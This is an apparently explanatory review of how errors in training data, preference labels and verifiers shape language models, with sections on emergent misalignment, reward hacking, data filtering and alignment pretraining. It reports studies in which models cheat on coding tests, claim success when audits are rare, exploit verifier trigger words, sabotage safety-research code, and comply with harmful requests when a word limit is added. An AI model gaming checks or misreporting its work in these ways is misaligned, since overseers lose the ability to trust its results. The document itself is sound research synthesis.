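OpenAI's team found that emergent misalignment was easy to undo. After GPT-4o had been trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code, further training on about 120 examples of secure code lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%. Correct health advice, though unrelated to programming, worked almost as well, lowering the score to 0.5%. The model retrained on secure code was less likely to write insecure code afterwards than the one retrained on health advice, so unrelated clean data seem to reduce the broad misbehaviour more than they reduce insecure coding. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some hadn't returned to their original level after 180 updates.

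Rao and colleagues at first saw an even faster recovery. About 40 examples of safe financial advice realigned their model, and it stayed aligned when they trained it on risky advice again. They later noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again. They write in the abstract that the rapid recovery also largely disappeared, but a graph of the matched runs still shows the model realigning soon after the switch to safe advice. The evidence that answer length caused the apparent immunity to risky advice is therefore stronger than the evidence that it caused the rapid recovery.

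Dubiński and colleagues tested recovery on prompts that resembled the bad data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When told to answer in the form of Python code, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, ten times the rate on the standard questions, and these came from two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

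## Errors and contradictions in preference labels and rewards

Fine-tuning gives a model finished answers to copy, while preference training and reinforcement learning score answers that models have written. Random scoring errors mostly slow learning, up to a sharp theoretical threshold where wrong answers earn reward as often as right ones. Errors that a model can learn to trigger are more dangerous, because a verifier may make them rarely at the start of training but constantly by the end.

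### Learning from comparisons

In preference training, people compare two answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. Developers often use these choices to fit a reward model, a network that scores answers. They model the probability that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B as 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where *d* is A's score minus B's. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

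Labellers often disagree. OpenAI's *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022) reports that its labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If independent mistakes caused all the disagreement, two labellers who each had an error rate of η would agree with probability 1 − 2η(1 − η), so 73% agreement would imply an error rate of about 16%. But some disagreement comes from differences in values or in how labellers read the guidelines.

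Flipping preference labels at random weakens a preference but doesn't reverse it, as long as fewer than half the labels flip. Suppose 90% of careful labellers prefer A to B, and a fifth of all labels then flip at random. A still wins 74% of the comparisons, but the fitted gap between the two scores shrinks from 2.2 to 1.0.

An early experiment found that added noise lowered performance more sharply as the noise rate approached 50%. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) measured models by their win rate, where a rate above 50% means that preference training helped. Ten more percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still helped at 45% noise but did harm at 50%. Angluin and Laird's formula suggests this pattern for a fixed dataset,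 because the number of labels needed grows ever faster as noise approaches 50%.

The three types of noise in that study did similar harm, but later work suggests that the type can matter. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, describes a recent experiment on preferences. In that experiment, errors that depended on features of what the labeller was judging badly degraded a leading noise-resistant method in some settings, and a method with no explicit noise correction often did better.

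### The threshold for a noisy verifier

A program, called a verifier, can often score answers to mathematics and coding problems. The model attempts each problem several times, and the verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. A common algorithm, GRPO, calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the average reward for all attempts at the same problem, then dividing by the standard deviation of those rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely.

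Suppose the verifier wrongly rejects correct answers at rate *a* and wrongly accepts wrong ones at rate *b*. A correct answer earns 1 − *a* on average and a wrong one earns *b*. Before the division by the standard deviation, the average advantage of being correct rather than wrong is therefore

J = 1 − a − b.

If a share *p* of attempts are correct, the average reward is *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*, and correct attempts beat it by (1 − *p*)J. In a simple selection model, each kind of attempt grows in proportion to its current share and its lead over the average, so

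dp/dt = J·p(1 − p).

The log-odds of a correct answer change by J per unit of training time. Noise slows learning when J is positive, stops it when J is zero, and reverses it when J is negative.

If a verifier rejects 20% of correct answers (*a* = 0.2) and accepts 30% of wrong ones (*b* = 0.3), correct answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.3, so J, the difference, is 0.5. A model then takes 8.8 units of time to go from 10% to 90% correct, compared with 4.4 with a perfect verifier. If *b* rises to 0.9, J is −0.1, and a model that starts at 90% correct falls to 10% after 44 units. The first case is realistic, since Gupta and Joshi cite a language model verifier that rejected 16.2% of correct mathematics answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, which also gives a J of about 0.5. A rule-based checker on the same problems rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones.

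The threshold is a true jump only if training continues without limit. After 10 units of training time, a model that starts at 50% correct reaches 73% if J = 0.1 and falls to 27% if J = −0.1. After 100 units, the figures are over 99.9% and under 0.1%, respectively. Training time plays the same role as the number of atoms in Kadanoff's magnet.

Developers often add a KL penalty, which penalises drift from the original model and removes the jump. With a penalty of strength β, the log odds in the simple model settle at their original value plus J/β. If β is 0.25 and the model starts at 50% correct, it ends at 98% with a perfect verifier (J = 1), 88% at J = 0.5, and 40% at J = −0.1. With the penalty, noise lowers final accuracy however long training lasts. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same threshold for GRPO and also finds that a KL penalty smooths it.

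### Testing the threshold

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on about 10,000 Python problems, with no KL penalty. They flipped the verifier's verdicts at random and ran each setting five times. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of new problems on the first attempt.

| Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
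| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Training helped when J was positive, did almost nothing at zero and destroyed the model's ability at −0.1. The simple model predicts these directions but not the size of the collapse. Clean training multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.8, so at J = −0.1 the odds should have fallen by about 6%, but they fell about ninetyfold. Rad and colleagues suggest that the real J may have been lower because their software scored overlong answers as zero. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy verifiers would eventually have produced as good a model as the clean one did.

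In the two rows with J = 0.3, wrongly accepting answers did more harm than wrongly rejecting them. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards may explain this. When few attempts are correct and the verifier rejects most of those, nearly all rewards are zero, so any correct attempt it accepts gets a large advantage. When the verifier accepts most wrong attempts, rewards vary more and each correct attempt gets a smaller advantage.

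### A verifier that is right on 98% of tasks

A high average J can hide tasks where J is negative. Suppose a verifier makes no mistakes on 98% of coding tasks. On the other 2%, the tests contradict the instructions, so an honest solution passes only 10% of the time, while code written just to pass the tests succeeds 90% of the time. J is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 on these flawed tasks, but its average over all tasks is 0.96. If the model initially cheats in 1% of its attempts at the flawed tasks, the selection model predicts that it will cheat in 90% of them after 8.5 units of training on such tasks. The trained model's overall score could still be about 98%.

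This happens only if the model can tell the flawed tasks from the others. If it can't, its behaviour depends on the average J, and cheating disappears. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that fits this account, in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions. J was −1 on those questions but 0.2 on average, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0%, close to the 75.9% it reached with clean rewards. Presumably the model couldn't tell from a question whether its rewards were reversed. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when only 30% of rewards were reversed, so a positive average J doesn't guarantee that training will succeed.

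The 2% matters more if the tests for the other tasks can't distinguish cheating from honest work. Both then earn full reward on those tasks, so the flawed tasks give cheating everywhere a higher total reward than working honestly.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The J formula treats *a* and *b* as fixed, but a model can change them by changing how it answers. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained one Qwen model and one OLMo model with deliberately flawed verifiers and tracked true accuracy separately. With a clean verifier, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%.

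Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. Rejecting correct answers in one common format also caused only a delay, because the models stopped using that format. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English didn't prevent learning. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers.

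Wrongly accepting answers was more harmful. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model mostly added the word to ordinary arithmetic, and accuracy stalled at about 64%. When the word was "python", the model began writing code and inventing the output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

Egashira and colleagues then repeated the experiment with many three-token triggers. The result depended largely on how often the trigger appeared before training and whether answers containing it tended to be right. Among triggers that went with wrong answers, common ones caused collapse and rare ones faded away. Triggers that went with right answers tended to spread and cause a plateau, because once every attempt earns reward, no attempt has an advantage and learning stops.

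A verifier with a lower error rate could produce a worse model. One verifier accepted any answer close enough to the true sum, and a stricter one accepted near misses only on one side of it. The stricter verifier made fewer errors at the start but did more damage, probably because it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate. If a trigger is rare at first, J is close to 1, so measuring J before training does not reveal the problem.

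In the selection model, a trick spreads faster when honest attempts succeed less often. If the trick always earns reward and honest attempts succeed at rate *c*, the log odds of using the trick grow at a rate of 1 − *c*. That rate is 0.8 when honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, but only 0.05 when they succeed 95% of the time. This fits a finding in Gupta and Joshi's survey that cheating becomes established most readily when legitimate reward is scarce.

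Real verifiers have such weaknesses. In one study in the survey, a language model judge tended to approve answers that opened like a chain of reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became just the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Which side of the threshold a run ended up on depended on chance, as in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues.

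### Why noise looks harmless in some studies and destructive in others

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems. They reversed the test results of every attempt in a random share of groups. The model trained without this noise scored 0.890. Scores stayed within one percentage point of that baseline at every tested noise rate up to 20%, then fell by about two points at 30% and by substantially more from 40%. The small losses are within the margin of uncertainty, since the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

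Reversing a whole group's rewards exactly reverses its advantages, so at noise rate η the average learning signal is multiplied by 1 − 2η and keeps its direction. Flipping individual attempts also creates false differences between equally correct attempts. If all eight attempts in a group are correct, an accurate verifier gives them the same reward, and none has an advantage. If the verifier wrongly fails one, that attempt gets an advantage of −2.6 and the other seven get +0.4. At 10% noise, such false differences would appear in 57% of all-correct groups. In the experiment, flipping individual attempts at that rate gave a best score of 0.864, compared with 0.891 for flipping whole groups.

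Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied the effect of wrong reference answers. Earlier researchers had reported that a model trained on 100% wrong answers did almost as well as one trained on correct ones. Zhu and Kang checked the dataset behind that result and found that 16.4% of its supposedly wrong answers were right. After removing them, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mixtures with different shares of wrong answers. Compared with clean training, average accuracy was 1.5 points lower at 10% wrong answers and 9.8 points lower at 100%. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose, and they found no share that was harmless.

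The wrong answers came from the model's own earlier attempts, so they were systematic errors it was already inclined to make. The model's average reward was 149% higher on this data than on clean data. The J formula gives a negative value for every question with a wrong reference answer, because the verifier rejects all correct answers. Yet even when every reference answer was wrong, the model was more accurate on its first attempt than before training, and about as accurate as a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format. Learning the format evidently offset the damage. With several attempts per question, however, the trained model solved fewer problems than the original model.

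Ordinary human errors did comparable harm. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 examples in a dataset that pairs questions with database queries. Training five models on the uncorrected version gave accuracy 5.7% to 12.1% lower than training them on the corrected one. Because 62% of the examples had errors, this is weak evidence about datasets with only a few mistakes.

### Models that improved under random rewards

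Random rewards can raise a model's accuracy even though their J is zero and they should teach it nothing about which answers are right. According to Gupta and Joshi, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) found that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards.

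One explanation is that the model had already seen the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the difference between Qwen and Llama and attributed it to contaminated training data. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of their text, while Llama 3.1 could complete 3.8%. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also traced the improvement to memorised answers. On a newer test, LiveMathBench, the gain was marginal, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. That suggests the model had learned to format its answers rather than solve more problems.

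Another explanation is clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, but a token at 90% can rise all the way to 100%. Random updates could therefore favour what the model already tends to write, such as the code-like reasoning that works well for Qwen. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that this bias is too small to carry a useful signal, and reports gains in models outside the Qwen family. It also notes that Qwen's starting score depends heavily on the wording of the prompt, so some of the apparent gain may come from a low baseline.

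*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes more broadly that random rewards can bring out behaviour that the starting model can already produce from the prompt. In one test, the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens and used uninformative rewards. Adding an instruction to solve a mathematics problem led to very different results from training on the random tokens alone. The cause remains disputed, but an experiment that reports learning from noisy rewards needs a control with random rewards.

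### Problems with no right answer

Many verifiers give 1 for matching the reference answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so any guess that might be right has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance. Adding unanswerable problems, such as ones with a missing premise, and rewarding the model for recognising them can correct this. Suppose a share *u* of the problems are unanswerable, the model can't tell which, and its guesses on the answerable ones are right at rate *g*. Abstaining earns *u* on average and guessing earns (1 − *u*)*g*, so abstaining is better only if *u* exceeds *g*/(1 + *g*). This threshold is 9% if guesses are right 10% of the time and 33% if they are right half the time. A model that can recognise a missing premise should need fewer unanswerable problems.

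Song, Shi and Zhao found in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) that ordinary reinforcement learning cut the rate at which models declined to answer unanswerable mathematics problems by more than 80%. Making unanswerable problems 10% of the training data restored much of the models' willingness to decline, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

Coding tasks can be ill-posed too. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of tests that language models had written to repair weak test suites, in which 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the reference solution. A model can pass such tests only by departing from the correct solution. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini deliberately created tasks whose tests conflicted with the correct solution, and found that leading models often cheated to pass. They tested finished models, so their results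 don't show how many contradictory tasks in training would teach a model to cheat.

### Cheating that spreads

Training on flawed tasks can change a model's behaviour well beyond those tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it in real coding environments with exploitable flaws. When the model learned to cheat, its scores on a range of misalignment tests also rose sharply. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and tried to sabotage code for safety research. This resembles the emergent misalignment that follows fine-tuning on harmful answers, except that the model produced the bad examples itself and the verifier rewarded them.

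Later safety training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but misalignment persisted when it worked as an agent. An inoculation prompt, which told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, largely prevented the wider misalignment, even though the model kept cheating. The experiments on homeopathic learning showed that such a prompt can itself become a trigger.

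Models can also pick up cheating from a small share of examples. In an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi describe, six models first trained by imitating worked solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. The others cheated little or not at all.

IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes related experiments with four flawed environments. In one, models graded their own answers and researchers audited only some of the grades. When audits were infrequent, the models learned to claim success regardless of the truth. If a false claim earns one point when unaudited and loses one when audited, lying earns a positive reward on average whenever the audit rate is below one half. Exploits learned in one environment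 generally transferred to others or helped models find new exploits, and student models learned them from a cheating teacher's outputs.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses why such traits spread using the Price equation, which biologists use to split a change in an average trait into two parts. One part is selection, measured by the covariance between the trait and reward, and the other is change in the trait itself as it passes on. If half of a model's attempts are correct, and 30% of correct attempts but 10% of wrong ones are flattering, flattery has a covariance of 0.05 with reward. It will therefore tend to spread even though the verifier never rewards it directly. Random verifier errors multiply this covariance by J, so they slow both learning and the spread of the trait.

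To test the equation, the researchers measured internal features at one layer of a model and trained only the later layers. This kept the features of any given text fixed, so only selection could change their average. The equation accurately tracked the changes over 20 updates. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether its average rose or fell, but not with the size of the change.

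Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a similar way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to suggest that more varied training makes a model more likely to seek reward for its own sake. In the toy model, whether reward-seeking becomes dominant depends on how common it is at the start and how varied the training is, and the rarer it is at first, the more variety it needs to cross that boundary.

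A simple calculation shows how such a boundary can arise. Suppose each environment has its own specialised habit that always earns reward there. A general strategy, such as seeking reward, always earns reward in every environment but starts out a thousand times rarer than each habit. If eight units of training are split evenly between two environments, the general strategy gains eight units of log odds and each habit gains four. The difference of four is less than the 6.9 needed to make up a factor of a thousand. If the same training is split between ten environments, the difference is 7.2, which is enough for the general strategy to overtake the habits. A model that had learned to seek reward would then cheat wherever J is negative, including in environments it had never seen, even though the share of flawed tasks hadn't changed.

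### Principles that conflict

Developers increasingly write the intended behaviour as a list of principles and have people or models grade answers against it. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) looked for contradictions in such lists by giving twelve leading models generated requests that force a choice between two legitimate values. Over 70,000 requests produced significant disagreement between models. Where OpenAI's models disagreed strongly, they were 5 to 13 times as likely to frequently break OpenAI's own specification. So disagreement is a useful sign of a contradiction or gap in the principles, but the study didn't train models on different shares of conflicting cases.

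The selection model suggests how training might resolve such a conflict. Suppose a request requires a choice between candour and kindness, and graders prefer the candid answer 60% of the time. A model that copied the graders' choices would be candid about 60% of the time. Under selection, candid answers receive an average reward 0.2 higher than kind ones, so long training without a KL penalty makes the model almost always candid. The favoured behaviour reverses when the graders' preference for candour crosses 50%, so a small change to the guidelines that moves it from 51% to 49% is enough to reverse it, even though no grader may have made a mistake.

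Contradictory criteria also seem to do more harm than missing ones. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, reversing the criteria in a grading rubric cut a model's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while incomplete rubrics lowered scores gradually. A more accurate judge doesn't solve the problem if the rubric is wrong. In another study they describe, a strong judge applied its rubric without the growing errors of a weak one, but judges who didn't use the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

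## What happens when developers filter or rebalance training data

In most experiments so far, researchers added bad examples to a dataset and measured how much worse a model became. Developers usually start with a flawed dataset and remove what they can. If a behaviour changes sharply when the share of bad data crosses a threshold, cleaning should sometimes produce a sudden improvement. Published studies of data curation report large improvements, but most compare one cleaned dataset with the original, so they can't show whether the improvement was sudden. Where researchers tried several amounts of bad data, behaviour mostly changed gradually, and removing bad data sometimes made models worse.

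Suppose 5% of 10,000 examples are bad, and a filter catches 90% of the bad ones but also flags 10% of the good ones. It removes 450 bad examples and 950 good ones, leaving 8,600 examples, of which 0.6% are bad. If a model trained on these behaves much better, the improvement could have come steadily as the share of bad examples fell from 5% to 0.6%, or all at once at some point in between, such as 2%. To find out, a developer would have to train several more models, each with a different portion of the removed examples put back.

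### Small, carefully chosen instruction sets

Two papers from 2023 suggested that a small amount of clean data could replace a much larger amount of ordinary data. *LIMA* fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 prompts and responses, without reinforcement learning. It used varied prompts but kept the responses in the consistent style of a helpful assistant. The paper also proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment training mainly teaches it which format and style to use with people.

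The team tested the model on 300 prompts and reported how often its answers beat those of other models. These win rates suggest that a model needs little data, but they don't show how clean the data must be. Testing that would require training a second model on the same 1,000 examples with some errors mixed in.

*AlpaGasus* (2023) selected about 9,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers, and trained models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on both the selection and the full set. The models trained on the selection did better on all four sets of test instructions. They also beat models trained on 9,000 random examples, so the gain came from which examples were kept and not just from having fewer. The selection may have helped because its answers were clearer or more detailed, rather than because fewer of them were wrong.

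Later work found limits to both results. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared versions of Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) fine-tuned either on LIMA's 1,000 examples or on 1,000 examples of a specific task, such as school mathematics problems. The task-specific examples gave far better results on the task, which is hard to explain if fine-tuning teaches only style.

Choosing good examples also proved harder than AlpaGasus had suggested. *Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) compared popular selection methods across several datasets, selection sizes and benchmarks. The methods often failed to consistently beat random selection, and selecting the examples could cost more than training on the whole dataset. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) tested pools of up to 5.8 million examples and found that many methods did worse than random selection,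 and some got worse as the pool grew. A simple method that selects examples using a pretrained model's internal activity consistently did better than more complex ones.

The gains from filtering instruction data, compared with random selection, vary with the dataset and the benchmark. This is mild evidence against a threshold in the proportion of bad examples above which general instruction-following gets much worse. If ordinary instruction data were slightly above such a threshold, even a mediocre filter should give a large and repeatable gain.

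### What else cleaning changes

Filtering usually changes more than the share of bad examples, and it can greatly shrink the dataset. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes filtering two public preference datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, to keep only pairs in which the preferred answer was safe and the rejected one unsafe. This left 10,931 of 92,840 pairs, or 11.8%.

Most of the discarded pairs weren't labelling mistakes. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the preferred answers were unsafe, because annotators had marked the safer of two answers even when both were unsafe. In HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe, because "rejected" often meant less helpful. A developer who wants a model to refuse harmful requests would count most of PKU-SafeRLHF as contradictory examples, while one who wants the model to prefer the less harmful of two answers might count very few.

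A model trained on the remaining 11.8% would have far less data to learn from, and perhaps a narrower range of subjects and easier choices. Comparing it with a model trained on a random 11.8% of the original pairs would control for the amount of data, but not for subject, difficulty or style. Style alone can matter a great deal, as Rao and colleagues found when they matched the lengths of safe and risky answers.

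Correcting bad examples instead of deleting them avoids much of this, because the prompts and dataset size stay the same. Zhu and Kang did this with their database queries. Correction is rarer than deletion in curation research, probably because deleting takes less work.

The source of the answers is another confound. Feuer and Hegde (2025), in *WildChat-50M*, collected responses from more than 50 models and built a training mixture that outperformed Tulu 3, a leading open mixture, with 40% as many examples. The two mixtures differ in both size and the source of their answers, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of errors.

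### Removing hazardous knowledge

Filtering has worked best against specific knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens and tried to filter out biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their first filter flagged any document with at least two terms from a list. In the stronger version, they removed every flagged document, about 8% to 9% of the data. In the weaker version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and returned some of them to the training data. The team kept the total amount of training text constant.

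One study tested all four combinations of strong and weak filtering in the main and final stages of pretraining. The unfiltered model averaged 39.7% on two tests of the knowledge the filters were meant to remove, while the filtered models averaged between 29.9% and 31.0%. On the harder test, where a model couldn't compare the answer options, the filtered models scored about as well as random guessing.

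These results show a clear benefit but not how much filtering is needed to get it. All four filters had nearly the same effect, so almost the whole decline happened between no filtering and the weakest filter in the comparison. The team also released a model with a much looser filter, which removed only 0.94% of documents in the main stage and 2.02% in the final one. Results for that model could help show how much filtering is enough, but the table comparing the filters omits it.

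The filtered models' lack of knowledge persisted through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, although the models could still use such information when it appeared in a prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues also added contradictory examples on purpose. They had a language model rewrite biology papers with false information and mixed the results into the final stage of pretraining. This gave no clear improvement over filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the tests. The team suspects that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better, and that the falsehoods were too inconsistent to form a coherent belief. The second suggestion is consistent with Krestnikov's finding that scattered errors mislead models less than errors that follow one false rule.

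### Toxic text that makes detoxification easier

Results are less encouraging when developers filter to change how a model behaves rather than what it knows. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran one of the few curation experiments that properly measured how a model changes as the share of unwanted data rises. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text and varied how many posts they added from the forum 4chan, from 0% to 25% of the data in five-point steps, with two models for each share.

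Before any further training, models trained on more 4chan text mostly wrote more toxic text. But after further training to reduce toxicity, models trained on some 4chan text wrote less toxic text than those trained on none. The table gives toxicity scores out of 100 on one set of prompts.

| 4chan share in pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 38.9 |
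| 5% | 38.4 | 33.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 27.5 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 26.9 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 29.3 |

Both columns fall gently and then rise, with no jump. The best share also depends on the method, and was about 15% here but 10% when the team used steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity.

Their explanation is that a model needs examples of toxicity to represent it separately from other concepts. If the model has seen very few, its internal direction for toxicity overlaps with unrelated ones, and suppressing that direction damages other abilities. In support of this, simple classifiers detected toxic text more accurately from the internal activity of a model whose training data was 25% 4chan text than from that of a model trained without any.

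Strong steering reduced toxicity to 2.6 in the model trained on 10% 4chan text and to 19.8 in the clean model, but it also raised loss on ordinary text more in the 4chan model. Medium steering of the 4chan model allows a fairer comparison, because its loss was then about the same as that of the strongly steered clean model. Its toxicity was 8.2, still less than half the clean model's. The amount of training text may also have affected these results, because the models with more 4chan text trained on more text overall, up to 25.7 billion tokens instead of 20.1 billion.

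*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) also found that deleting unsafe text could backfire. The researchers scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the data. Later safety training taught all the models to refuse harmful requests, so the researchers fine-tuned them again on harmless mathematics problems and measured how often harmful requests then succeeded.

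The success rate was 38.8% for the model trained on the original data and 43.8% for one trained only on text with a score of 0. Adding unsafe text rewritten with explanations of its risks lowered the rate to 33.6%. Adding dialogues that refused harmful requests lowered it to 25.1%, and adding educational texts about why such requests are harmful lowered it to 20.0%. Each step changed both the kind and the amount of data, so these five rates don't show the effect of amount alone.

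Both results seem to conflict with the controlled mixtures, in which bad examples usually did harm. Much of the conflict disappears because harmful text doesn't always contradict the intended behaviour. A web page about a lynching, for example, doesn't show an assistant helping with a harmful request, and it may teach the model to recognise one. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise knowledge comes from a small number of documents and is lost when they are removed, whereas a tendency such as toxicity can emerge without any particular document.

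Image generators show the same limit. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), researchers trained image models on data with different proportions of unsafe pictures and found that unsafe output rose steadily with that proportion. Models trained without unsafe pictures still produced some unsafe images, 9.6% in the set-up with a safer text encoder. The researchers attribute this to the models' ability to combine elements of individually safe pictures. Fine-tuning on safe pictures then raised every model's rate of unsafe output, and narrowed the gap between models trained with 0% and 10% unsafe pictures from 9.8 percentage points to 6.9.

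### Documents about how AI systems behave

Pretraining text also contains many descriptions of AI systems, including stories in which they turn against people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn to behave as these texts describe. They trained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and gave each model thousands of scenarios with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. They wrote millions of synthetic documents based on about two thirds of these scenarios and held back the rest to check whether any effect would generalise.

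| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added on aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding aligned documents equal to 1% of the data helped much more than removing the 9% that discussed AI. The filter also removed neutral and positive discussion, so the filtered model was trained on little text that could guide it when it had to act as an AI in a difficult situation. Adding misaligned documents had a small effect, perhaps because ordinary web text already contains a lot of similar material.

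Tice and colleagues tried only one amount of each kind of document, so they can't say how much effect a smaller share, such as 0.1%, would have had. They did vary when the documents appeared in training. After later fine-tuning and preference training, a model that had seen aligned documents throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for a model that had seen about a tenth as many, all at the end of pretraining. As in the poisoning experiments, the overall share of examples is a poor guide to their effect if they can appear at different points in training. Each condition had only one training run, because pretraining is expensive.

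The test is also narrow. It consists of short questions with two options, and the models never went through reinforcement learning. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (OpenAI, March 2026) repeats the experiment in a pipeline closer to the company's own. OpenAI started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of its 2025 reasoning models. It trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the aligned documents and another on the same number of tokens of the misaligned ones, and left a third without either. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

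On the original questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. The effect faded on tests less similar to those questions. In realistic conversations, the two models trained on documents behaved about equally well on most tests, and at least as well as the third model. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on misaligned documents did better than the one trained on aligned documents. When the models worked as agents, their average scores didn't differ significantly. On both groups of tests, further reinforcement learning affected scores more than the choice of documents did.

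OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment failures, whether the failures end well or badly, may make the subject more prominent to a model and so help it learn good behaviour later. This would resemble the benefit of toxic text in Li and colleagues' experiments. But OpenAI's experiment tested only one amount of documents, with one run per condition, so a larger amount might have had a lasting effect. It also used the documents alone, whereas Tice and colleagues mixed them with other text.

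### Filtering real post-training data

Companies publish little about the effects of their own filters. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers say they filter harmful content from pretraining data, but that none gives precise details of how much they removed or how they measured success. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists duplicates, sexual content and personal information among the material Beam's developers filtered, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work. Better evidence comes from the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes their training data.

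In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri report an unintended exception to OLMo 2's refusals. Before preference training, the 7-billion-parameter model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterwards, it still refused the plain request, but complied 95% of the time when the user added "no more than 50 words". Adding formatting instructions to other harmful requests had a similar effect.

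They traced this to contradictory examples among the 378,000 preference pairs. The preferred answer complied with some requests for crude or sexual stories and refused others, while the rejected answer did the opposite. These contradictions arose unintentionally when a language model graded several answers to each prompt and the highest-scoring answer became the preferred one.

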